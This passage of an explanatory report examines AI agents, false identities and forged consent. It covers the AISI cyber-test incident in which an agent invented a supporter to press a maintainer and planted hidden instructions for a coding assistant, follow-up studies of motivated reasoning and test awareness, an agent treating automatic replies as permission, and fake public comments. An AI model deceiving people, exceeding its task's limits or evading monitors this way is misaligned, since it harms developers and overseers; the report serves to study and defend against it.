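A forced shutdown provided some support for Li's method. The site went offline for 44 hours and afterwards required owners to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, as expected if people were paying attention to the irregular accounts. But two other possible signs of human involvement, the content of posts and the owners' profiles, were not associated with timing. Li takes this to mean that the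 three measures capture different things, but it also means that content and profiles do not corroborate the classification based on timing.

Moltbook's agents are also only partly autonomous. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that they follow files in which people set the agents' beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent could keep to its schedule while promoting whatever its owner had written. Researchers have also had trouble identifying who is posting. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) analyses the site's posts but does not verify that all the accounts were non-human.

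Even without fake accounts, agents may agree without having formed their views independently. The Institute for Security and Technology describes early research in which agents that interact repeatedly settle on shared conventions and biases, which a small, committed minority can overturn once it passes a certain size. An approver who consults several agents from the same network may therefore hear one view several times.

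### The falling cost of deception

Criminals impersonated executives, and governments ran false accounts, long before AI agents existed. Zafar, Nemecek and Ayday (2026), in *The End of Trust*, argue that security depended on how much effort it took to do this well. An attacker could spend weeks preparing a convincing approach to one target or send a crude message to millions. Companies taught staff to look for clumsy wording and generic greetings because mass-produced fraud usually contained them. Attackers could always defeat reputation systems and calls to confirm a request, but for most of them the likely gain didn't justify the effort.

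A lower cost can have a large effect even if the deception gets no better. Suppose that inventing five convincing customers for Northfield costs a fraudster €1,000 in labour, and that one company in 50 falls for it. An €18,400 invoice then brings in an average of €368 per attempt, so the fraud loses money. If agents cut the cost to €10, the fraud earns an average of €358 per attempt with the same success rate. Like Douceur's puzzles, writing a plausible reference used to be a modest test of resources, and AI lets more identities pass it.

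Zafar and colleagues also describe an "Infinite Impostor", an agent that secretly relays messages between two people and poses as each of them to the other. The two people already trust each other, so the agent doesn't have to build trust over time.

The paper makes an argument about costs without measuring them, and the crime statistics it cites support only part of that argument. Business email compromise exposed victims worldwide to more than $55.5 billion in losses between October 2013 and December 2023, mostly before capable language models were widely available. Criminals could already afford to deceive people convincingly when the sums were large. Cheaper deception should therefore matter most for targets that were previously not worth the effort, such as a manufacturer with an invoice for €18,400.

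The record of influence operations is a further reason for caution. During the 2016 Twitter campaign by Russia's Internet Research Agency, 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or voter turnout. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge this result but reply that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that its reliance on human staff made it expensive and slow to adapt. AI could remove those limits, but it would not increase the number of readers. An analysis cited by Li found that more than 93% of comments on Moltbook, where posting took almost no effort, received no reply.

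A false reference reaches its target more easily because the approver goes looking for it. Twitter users in 2016 also had many other sources of information about the candidates, while the finance manager may find only what Northfield itself has supplied. The lack of a measurable effect on voters is therefore weak evidence that invented customers would fail.

Even when deception is easy, fraudsters still have to move the money out of reach. About €59 million of the €95 million taken from Fideuram was no longer missing by September.

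### Why detecting fakes does not establish independence

Software that recognises artificial text, voices and faces is one possible defence. Zafar and colleagues expect it to become less effective because it detects traces left by particular AI models, and newer models leave different traces or none. A detector also has to work on every model, including ones that do not exist yet, whereas an attacker only has to evade the detectors in use.

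Even a perfect detector would not tell the manager which references to count. Whether AI produced a message and whether the message adds independent evidence are separate matters:

| Reference for Northfield | Made with AI? | Independent evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| A real customer writes about its own experience | No | Yes |
| A real customer uses AI to translate its account | Yes | Yes |
| Northfield pays a stranger to write praise | No | No |
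| Two colleagues repeat a claim from the same forged email | No | No |
| Northfield generates a customer and its reference | Yes | No |

A detector would reject the useful translated reference and accept the worthless paid praise. Its errors may also be linked. Suppose it catches 90% of fakes. If its errors were independent, five fakes would all get through once in 100,000 attempts. But if a fraudster makes all five with the same tool, whatever lets one through may let them all through, and the chance could be as high as one in ten.

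Schroeder and colleagues therefore recommend looking for coordination between accounts rather than judging each post by itself. Li's study shows that this can work against crude operations. After Moltbook intervened, the share of activity from the accounts that had commented in near-unison fell from 32.1% to 0.5%. But a swarm could vary its wording and timing, and real supporters of a cause often post in bursts, so platforms will miss some coordinated accounts and accuse some genuine ones. The method also needs a lot of data, so it is more useful to a platform that can compare thousands of accounts than to the finance manager, who has only five emails.

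Identity credentials could stop one person from posing as five, but they would not reveal that Northfield had paid five real people. The manager can reduce both risks by finding customers without Northfield's help and contacting them before Northfield knows whom to influence. Five good references obtained that way would again multiply the odds by close to 32, if the customers had not relied on one another's opinions.

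## An AI agent used false identities to press a software maintainer

In July 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test, an AI agent invented a supporter for its own request. It was trying to convince a software developer who didn't know about the test. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes what happened.

### The test and its settings

AISI tested how well AI models can break into computer networks. Each agent had to work without help to retrieve a protected piece of data from a cyber range, which is a simulated network. Seven models made 122 attempts on two ranges.

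AISI let the agents use the open internet so they could download tools. It also switched off the model developers' cyber safeguards, the filters that normally block hacking. Both were common practice in tests of a model's maximum ability. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI did not tell the models to avoid the internet or forbid them to deceive people. Such instructions had not seemed necessary because the models had alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend.

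The agents could not reach AISI's other systems, and none tried to. But no technical intercept checked what they did on the internet. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions there, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%). This is not a reliable estimate of the model's normal rate of misconduct, even for this test, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

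### A code change and an invented supporter

The most serious attempt involved an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. A maintainer decides whether to merge each proposed change and is therefore an approver, although the maintainer in this case had never agreed to supervise an AI agent.

The agent had wrongly concluded that taking over the project would get it into the test network. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* traces the mistake to the maintainer's email address, whose domain also appeared in the test network's records. The agent researched the project's maintainers, adopted a false identity and proposed a change that contained malicious code.

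Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, examined the change and warned publicly that it would install malware. The agent then edited the code to make it look harmless, argued with Demir and kept urging the maintainer to accept the change. It said the malicious part was an accidental leftover from private testing. The agent also used a second account to pose as a user of the software who had reviewed the change and found it helpful.

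Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI, and the two accounts made him doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Anthropic's Claude to help examine it, and confirmed it was malicious. The maintainer closed the request for security reasons.

The agent also sent harmful files to this maintainer and another developer, and planted hidden instructions for the maintainer's AI coding assistant. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty."

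Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called the behaviour "interactive deception" in a Reuters story carried by Carrier Management (2026). When Demir objected to the agent's false message, the agent changed its story and produced a witness. The witness added no independent evidence, for the same reason that five references written by Northfield add none, but it still unsettled a reviewer who was right.

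### What stopped the merge

The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring did not flag unusual traffic leaving a test machine until the morning of 28 July. Staff found the malicious code request, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The monitoring was not designed to track what agents did during a test, so it could not have blocked a message to the maintainer. According to Digital Health Insights, the agent stopped trying to manipulate people only when it reached its token limit, a cap on how much text it could process. The code request stayed open until the maintainer closed it.

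A rule on GitHub, the website that hosts the project, may also have helped. Red Sky Alliance reports that GitHub does not run automated checks on a newcomer's first proposed change until a maintainer approves them, which gave the reviewer time to look. The rule only added a delay, and people still had to recognise the code as malicious.

Demir could do this because he had the code. Whatever the two accounts claimed about their motives or experience, he could settle the question by running the program. The finance manager has no such test and would have to ask the warehouse about Northfield's parts.

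AISI concluded that some of the attempts came close to succeeding, and that "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" stopped them. The details support that judgement, since Demir had no duty to check the project and he wavered. A single refusal is also weak evidence of how often reviewers would refuse, because reviewers who caught such code only half the time would still produce this outcome in half of all cases. Even with nobody arguing with them, the programmers tested by Dissanayake and colleagues left most silent defects unfixed.

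A separate Mythos 5 incident suggests that even unreliable review was better than none. Red Sky Alliance reports that Anthropic examined 141,006 of its own test runs and found one in which the model published malware on PyPI, a public library of software packages. Nobody has to approve a new PyPI package before others can install it, and within an hour 15 real systems had downloaded and run the malware. One incident with an approver and one without are too few to measure the effect of approval, but the difference in outcome is what one would expect if approval helps.

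AISI has since said it will monitor tests as they run, with the ability to block actions, and will give agents internet access only when someone can justify it.

### A misconfigured task and an uncertain belief

The August report gives two reasons for caution about the agent's motives. The first is a mistake by the testers. In some runs, agents attempting the newer, harder range received the instructions for the older one and wrongly believed that no solution existed within the limits of the task. An agent that thinks its task is impossible may be more likely to look for forbidden routes. However, some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions, and AISI could not confirm that the error made matters worse.

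The second is that AISI could not tell whether the model understood that its targets were real. At some points its reasoning treated them as real, and at others as part of the exercise. The malicious code would have done the same damage either way, but the difference affects what to expect from the model elsewhere. A model that knowingly deceives real people would need stronger controls than one that deceives only people it has good reason to consider fictional, which would be safe once somebody corrected its mistake.

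### Replaying the attack with better information

AISI tested this in October. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) introduced the work, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported the experiments.

During a long task, a model periodically summarizes its earlier work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They removed wording such as "persona", which wrongly implied that the maintainer was fictional, and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some trials the model resumed the task, with another program simulating the internet. In others the researchers asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

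With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the limits, but this answer had no effect on what it did when it resumed the task. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 trials, counting trials where it only got as far as preparing. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25.

Facts about who was real therefore had little effect on the model's behaviour, while an explicit prohibition had a large effect. The prohibition was in the model's own notes, and it might have worked even better in the user's instructions, where such a rule would normally appear. Even so, 3 failures in 25 are too many for a company to rely on a written rule alone.

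Other models showed the same inconsistency. Six of the seven compared often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models still showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

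Järviniemi and colleagues also examined why Mythos 5 so often called the maintainer simulated, and identified 15 kinds of invalid reason. The most common, found in 90% of the model's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep one. In 12% of answers the model treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, even though it had been in use only since June 2026.

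Every invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that helped complete a task, whether or not the evidence supported them. They had no access to the training records, so this remains a hypothesis. They also relied on the model's written reasoning, which may not show what caused its behaviour.

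Such reasoning is a problem for oversight because some monitors read it to decide whether an action is acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of one of its own incidents, which found that the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 because the model had described its attack as legitimate. An approver who has only the agent's summary of a pending action is in the same position.

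### Why newer models attacked less

For a broader test, the researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed. They recorded how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target, and the reasons models gave for not doing so.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
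| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the limits or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the limits or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the limits or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the limits or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the limits or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both had an attack rate of zero. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical difficulties, so it might attack if the attack were easier. Opus 4.8 gave similar reasons, but it ran out of space for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs, so its measured rate may be too low.

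Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they were also more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. If the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test, they might behave worse when they don't suspect one. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute it to better alignment. Both explanations could be partly right, and repeating the same challenges would not show how much each contributed, because the newer models would recognise those too.

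### GPT-6 Astra and the automatic reply

AISI first used these challenges in September to examine an OpenAI model. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The October figures for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are slightly higher. Astra sometimes invented contributors, offered useful changes before a malicious one, or used false accounts to dispute an accurate security review. All the projects and maintainers were simulated, and OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off.

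On the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks, Astra attempted delivery in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions, it did so in 4 of 49. As in the Mythos 5 replays, the explicit rule prevented most attacks but not all.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked the user to permit a specific action in 82% of runs. There was no user, and the test software answered every question with a standard message telling the model to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic. There appeared to be an approval step, but no person made the decision. Developers could remove this ambiguity with an automatic reply stating that no one has approved the action.

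These results may overstate what Astra would do to real people. In the October test, it correctly stated in 89% of runs that the responses to its tool calls were fabricated. A model that thinks nobody can get hurt may behave worse than usual, unlike one that suspects an alignment test, which may behave better. Souly and colleagues reply that Astra sometimes attacked targets it had described as probably real, and that it broke the limits of its task whether or not it thought they were real. Some of its evidence of fabrication was also wrong, as when it called a 64-character code fake because it had counted 63 characters.

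### From a permissive test to ordinary use

AISI says its settings did not reflect how the public uses these models, and in August it had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The cyber safeguards would probably have blocked much of what the agents did. However, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation for defensive security work, without the safety classifiers built into its public counterpart, Fable 5. Some organisations therefore use the model without those filters, though presumably with other tasks and instructions.

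The kind of task is a bigger obstacle to generalising. Every experiment here used a hacking challenge, in which the agent is supposed to attack something and has to work out which targets are permitted, whereas an agent that processes invoices isn't supposed to attack anything. The manufacturer therefore can't use the incident or the simulations to estimate how often its agent would invent a customer to get Northfield paid.

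But the manufacturer cannot assume that cyber safeguards would prevent it, because those filters screen for hacking and a polite reference from an invented customer involves no hacking. The incident shows that a model can use false identities without anyone suggesting it when it needs a person's approval to reach its goal. Researchers would have to study agents doing office work to learn how common this is in offices.

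### The xz Utils case

People had used the same method against a maintainer before. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. In 2022 Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had been sending useful changes since late 2021. Several other accounts, apparently belonging to impatient users, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to share control. Collin replied that long-term health problems had limited what he could do. By early 2023 Jia Tan could add code directly, and soon began publishing releases.

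In February and March 2024, two releases published under the name Jia Tan contained a hidden backdoor that could have given an attacker access to a large number of computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it because remote logins on his test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He disclosed it on 29 March, before most stable versions of Linux had adopted the affected releases. Nobody has publicly established who was behind Jia Tan. Investigators suspect that the same people ran the complaining accounts, because those accounts left almost no other trace, but nobody has publicly proved it.

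In both cases, someone wanted a maintainer's approval and used seemingly independent identities to support the request. The xz operation took more than two years, while the AI agent's effort lasted four days at most. The slower approach worked better because Jia Tan had a long record of useful contributions before the malicious code appeared. Astra sometimes submits harmless changes first, which is a small version of the same tactic, although no AI agent described here has kept it up for months.

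The requests also differed in how much control each maintainer would give up by agreeing. The AI agent needed the maintainer to accept one change, which the maintainer could refuse. The accounts around Jia Tan asked Collin to share his authority, and once he agreed, the malicious code did not need his approval. An independent review of every release might have given someone else a chance to reject that code.

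People outside the approval process discovered both attacks by examining the software itself. Demir ran the suspicious code, and Freund investigated a delay. Neither had to decide which accounts to trust, but each found the problem only because he happened to look.

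## Consent that nobody gave: forged approvals and fabricated public support

The invented supporters in the Mythos 5 and xz cases were meant to persuade a real maintainer to make a decision. Someone who synthesises consent skips the persuasion and attributes a decision to people who never made it.

Accounts of valid consent in law, medicine and philosophy differ in detail, but most include four elements. There must be a real person who is entitled to decide. That person must have the relevant information, be free to refuse, and do something that expresses agreement. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, defines consent to the use of personal data as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of someone's wishes. Its preamble excludes silence and pre-ticked boxes. An approval of the Northfield invoice could lack any of the four:

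| Element | How the approval could lack it |
|---|---|
| A real person entitled to decide | The yes comes from an invented employee, or from a real one with no authority over payments |
| Relevant information | The manager believes a false report that the parts have arrived |
| Freedom to refuse | Somebody threatens the manager's job |
| An act that expresses agreement | The agent treats silence, or approval of a different bill, as a yes |

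Persuasion mostly damages the second element, and coercion damages the third. Forged and misattributed approvals usually lack the first or the fourth, so nobody has to change the manager's mind.

### Confirmation from the wrong person

An agent may ask for approval and accept it from someone who has no right to give it. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe several cases in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave six agents email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and control of their own virtual computers. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled it. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

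In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner emailed the agent a secret and then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it suggested resetting its whole email account. It asked the researcher to confirm, and the researcher did so twice. The agent then wiped the email setup, which the owner had to reinstall, and reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still on the email provider's server. The agent was right to seek clear approval before a drastic step, but it asked the person making the request instead of the owner.

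Agents also gave strangers information from 124 of their emails. One agent refused a researcher posing as its owner because it noticed that the researcher was using a different account. When the same researcher opened a new private conversation, the agent had no record of the earlier attempt and accepted the researcher as its owner. It then deleted its memory files and handed over administrative access.

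Two other agents reached the right conclusion through faulty reasoning. They received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. Both suspected a trick, asked the owner's chat account whether it was genuine, and treated a yes as proof, but an impostor controlling the account would also have said yes. Each agent then took the other's agreement as further confirmation, although both were relying on the same reply.

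Shapira and colleagues trace such failures to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a reliable representation of whom an agent works for, whom it is only talking to and what it owes each of them. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most recently, urgently or forcefully. In the AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra made a more basic mistake. It sometimes took an automatic reply as permission when there was no person to give it.

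The study looked for examples of failure and did not estimate how often they happen. Its agents had no restrictions on their tools. Some attacks failed, including more than a dozen variations on fake system commands. Much of the problem can also be solved outside the model. If separate software sends each approval request to the owner's registered phone and applies the answer only to that action, fooling the agent is not enough to get the action approved. The request to approve the reset would have gone to the owner, who would presumably have refused.

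### Permissions that outlive their purpose

Even when the right person has approved something, the agent may apply that approval to something else. Suppose the finance manager goes on leave in January and lets the agent pay urgent suppliers without asking. If nobody cancels the permission, the agent can still use it to pay Northfield in June, although the manager agreed only to a temporary arrangement.

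Bucci, Caballero and Karp call this "ghost execution" in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft written for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry standards group. They attribute it to systems that check authority when they grant it but not when an agent uses it. The usual records show that someone gave permission but not why, so software cannot tell when the reason no longer applies. They also want systems to check whether the person behind a permission can still change or withdraw it. If a manager is in hospital and cannot cancel a permission, an agent would normally carry on as before.

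Combined permissions can also affect people whom nobody asked. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a company's customer records and write to its marketing platform. If the agent moves the records to the platform, it puts customers' data to a new use. The employee who set up the agent approved both permissions, but the customers never agreed to the transfer.

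Asking again before every step would bring back approval fatigue, and Bucci and colleagues warn that tired users respond by granting broader permissions. Expiry dates help, but they are a crude way to track whether a permission's purpose still exists. A permission that expired when the manager returned from leave would have covered the original need and excluded Northfield.

### When an agent clicks "I agree"

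Contract law has long had rules for representatives who exceed their instructions. *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) applies those rules to AI agents in Europe. An agent has no legal personality, so it cannot consent itself and can only express its user's will. When it clicks "I agree", it binds the user only within the authority the user gave it (its mandate).

Suppose the manufacturer authorises its agent to accept contracts of up to €5,000, and the agent clicks "I agree" on Northfield's €18,400 contract. On Rida's account, Northfield generally could not enforce the contract. The main exception is apparent authority, which protects a supplier who had good reason to think the agent was authorised. If the manufacturer had let the agent sign contracts above €5,000 for months, an honest supplier might be able to rely on that. The manufacturer could then be bound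 by a contract that nobody there had agreed to.

If the contract were within the limit, the click would normally bind the manufacturer even though no employee had read the terms. The manufacturer could still challenge the contract on the traditional grounds of mistake or fraud (roughly, missing information) or duress (roughly, missing freedom). Northfield's lie about the parts would strongly support a fraud claim, but the manufacturer would have to prove it, probably after the money had gone.

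Rida expects the EU's new digital identity wallets to help establish an agent's authority. A wallet could carry a certificate stating that an agent may spend up to €100 for a named person, and a seller could check it before accepting an order. That check would have exposed the €18,400 contract immediately, but it would not catch a purchase within the limit that goes against what the user wants. Courts have also not yet settled how the old tests apply when an agent's faulty recommendation caused the mistake.

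### Predicted consent

An agent might not ask for approval if it can predict the answer. Medical ethicists have debated a similar idea for patients who can no longer speak for themselves. Relatives often decide for these patients, and under the usual standard, called substituted judgement, they should choose what the patient would have chosen. A 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that relatives and other representatives predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly only 68% of the time.

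In 2014 Rid and Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", a statistical model of what similar people say they would want. In 2024 Earp and colleagues went further and suggested a language model trained on the patient's own writing and past decisions. They argue mainly that doctors and relatives who aim to follow the patient's wishes should use the most accurate evidence of those wishes.

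The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin developed the objection that bare statistics about similar people are the wrong kind of reason for a conclusion about this patient. A personalised model partly avoids this problem by using the patient's own words, but those words may be years old, and people's preferences can change when they become ill. The model's accuracy is also hard to check in the cases that matter, because the patient can no longer say whether it was right. Some patients also care more about having their family decide than about getting the treatment they would have picked.

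Both sides can accept that a prediction is not consent, because the patient has done nothing that expresses agreement. Ronald Dworkin made the general point in 1973, when he wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all." In the medical proposals, the relative still makes the decision, informed by the prediction.

An AI agent has less reason than a doctor to rely on predictions. Doctors use a predictor because they cannot ask the patient, but an agent's user can usually answer, and the agent would often use a predictor just to save the user a few seconds. High accuracy can also mislead. If the finance manager would approve 95 of every 100 payment requests, a program that always predicts yes is right 95% of the time but stops none of the five that the manager would reject. Northfield's request would probably be one of those five.

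It isn't always clear what such a program should predict, either. When participants in Yan's study approved actions they had earlier ruled out, a model that learned from their stated rules would have predicted refusal, while one that learned from their clicks would have predicted approval.

People can, however, agree in advance to let an agent act on its predictions. A manager who tells it to file invoices where the manager probably would has consented to that method, and a misfiled invoice is easy to move. That instruction does not cover an irreversible payment to a stranger. Predictions are also safer as a reason to stop than as a reason to go ahead. If the agent expects the manager to refuse, it can drop the request or ask, and a wrong guess does little harm. If it wrongly expects approval and pays, the manufacturer may lose €18,400.

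### Millions of comments in other people's names

Public bodies also ask for people's views before they act. In the United States, federal agencies must publish most proposed rules and let anyone comment on them. Agencies must consider relevant comments but need not follow the majority, so a comment is not strictly consent. But officials often treat many comments as a sign of public support, and anyone who files a comment in another person's name claims that person's agreement.

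In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies extra for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments on the proposal. In 2021 the New York Attorney General's office concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, Associated Press, 2021).

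About 8.5 million of the fakes came from a $4.2 million campaign for repeal, run through Broadband for America. The campaign hired marketing firms to recruit supporters with gift cards and prize draws. Nearly all of these firms instead "simply fabricated consumers' responses", according to the investigation's findings, quoted by Common Dreams (2021).

Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) notes that the side in favour of net neutrality also produced fake comments, 9.3 million by the investigation's count. A single college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million of them, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The student used made-up names, so nobody could have agreed to the comments.

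Researchers had noticed much of the fraud soon after the comment period closed, because many comments repeated the same sentences with a few words swapped. One analysis judged only about 800,000 comments to be unique and probably authentic, and by some estimates more than 99% of these opposed repeal. People who write their own comments may differ from those who sign a form letter, so this percentage isn't a fair measure of public opinion. Comparing texts also didn't reliably show who was behind the fakes. An early count found only about 5 million comments supporting net neutrality, which is impossible if 9.3 million fakes supported it. The Attorney General's figures are more reliable because her office investigated the senders.

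The FCC voted 3–2 for repeal in December 2017. The Attorney General's office found that many of the comments had given the decision "cover", but the FCC's chairman already favoured repeal, so the comments probably did not change the outcome. Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. The investigation found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, but they had apparently not checked whether any of the public support they paid for was real.

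### A thousand machine-written comments

The swapped words revealed that the 2017 comments were fake. In October 2019, the researcher Max Weiss tested whether officials could still detect fakes if every comment was different. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* describes how Weiss used GPT-2, an early language model that is very weak by today's standards, to write comments on Idaho's proposal to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

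Weiss picked 1,001 coherent comments from about 2,000 that the model had written, and a program submitted them to the federal government's website over four days. They made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments received. The site had accepted about 90% of them before it blocked the computer sending them, and the rest arrived from other addresses.

Weiss then asked 108 online workers, all of whom had passed a test with obvious examples, to judge whether comments in a sample were written by a person or a machine. They classified 49.63% correctly, about as well as by guessing. They recognised only 31% of the machine-written comments and attributed a third of the human ones to a machine. The workers spent about 13.5 seconds on each comment, and an official who knew the subject might have done better, but no official reported a problem before Weiss did.

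The false comments had no effect on the decision, because Weiss told the agency about them on the first working day after the comment period and formally withdrew them. Weiss estimated that repeating the exercise would cost under $100, or less than ten cents a comment. If the broadband campaign spent its whole budget on fakes, each one cost about 49 cents.

### The disputed emails in Southern California

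In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 to reject rules that would have put fees on new gas heaters and encouraged electric ones. Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, although most items on its agenda attract only a handful.

The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertised itself as an AI-powered platform for public campaigns. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, attributes them to AI in its headline, but its text acknowledges that it is not clear how the campaign used the technology. CiviClick's chief executive later denied using AI to write them, as reported by Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat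 rules?*

A person may consent to an email that AI wrote in their name, and the marketing firms of 2017 invented consent without a language model. In Southern California, agency staff noticed that several messages under different names came from the same CiviClick address, and that one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own staff had written. They contacted 172 of the named senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them.

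Three denials are good evidence that someone used at least a few names without permission, but very weak evidence about the other 20,000 emails. Even if the five people who replied had been a random sample, the share of unauthorised messages could have been anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were not a random sample, because people annoyed to find their name on a stranger's letter may be more likely to reply. The agency called its check inconclusive.

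It is also uncertain whether the emails changed the vote. Agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that they almost certainly influenced it, and the consultant behind the campaign boasted that the platform "made the ultimate difference", though he was promoting his own work in a sponsored article. He also said that almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups had opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge them in court. Still, the result would have been reversed if two members had changed their votes, so even a modest influence could have been decisive. The board sent the proposals back to a committee.

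Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the people named as senders had not written them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments submitted in their names against clean-air rules. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a group fighting those rules claimed victory when regulators recommended a delay.

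### Surveys answered by AI

Researchers choose whom to survey, which should make a survey harder to flood than a comment website, but many surveys now recruit people online and pay them a small fee. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood published an experiment in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* with an AI agent that answered surveys by itself. The agent took on an invented person's age, education and politics, remembered its earlier answers and kept them consistent. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless or automated respondents.

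Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 false answers, at about five cents each, would have changed the leader in each of seven national polls before the 2024 presidential election. These numbers are small because the polls were nearly tied. In a survey of 1,500 people that splits 60 to 40, it would take 301 false answers to reverse the majority. Westwood did not show that anyone had altered a published poll this way, but the usual checks would not have revealed it, so the absence of known cases is only weak reassurance.

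An agency that distrusts the public comments it receives and wants to run an online survey instead would therefore need to recruit people by a route the attacker doesn't control, such as letters to randomly chosen home addresses. Even then, a recipient could let an AI agent fill in the answers.

### Asking the people named

Contacting commenters is the most direct test of whether they agreed. If the agency in Southern California had chosen its 172 people at random and all of them had replied, it could have estimated the share of unauthorised emails to within about eight percentage points. The same sample size would give roughly that precision for 20,000 emails or 20 million. But many people would ignore an unexpected message asking them to confirm an email they don't remember, or take it for a scam. Agencies could follow up by post and telephone, which costs more but would be affordable for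 a few hundred names.

Confirming that a person sent a comment is easier when the comment arrives. Weiss suggests sending a code to the commenter's email address or phone and accepting the comment only after the person enters it. This would prevent someone from using a resident's real address without the resident's knowledge, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who creates thousands of new addresses. It would still leave a trail for investigators.

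### Weighing arguments instead of counting them

Agencies can also give less weight to the number of comments they receive. If 20,000 emails object that electric heaters are expensive, the agency has one argument to answer. It needs the same answer whether the emails came from 20,000 residents or one consultant, so inventing more people would achieve nothing.

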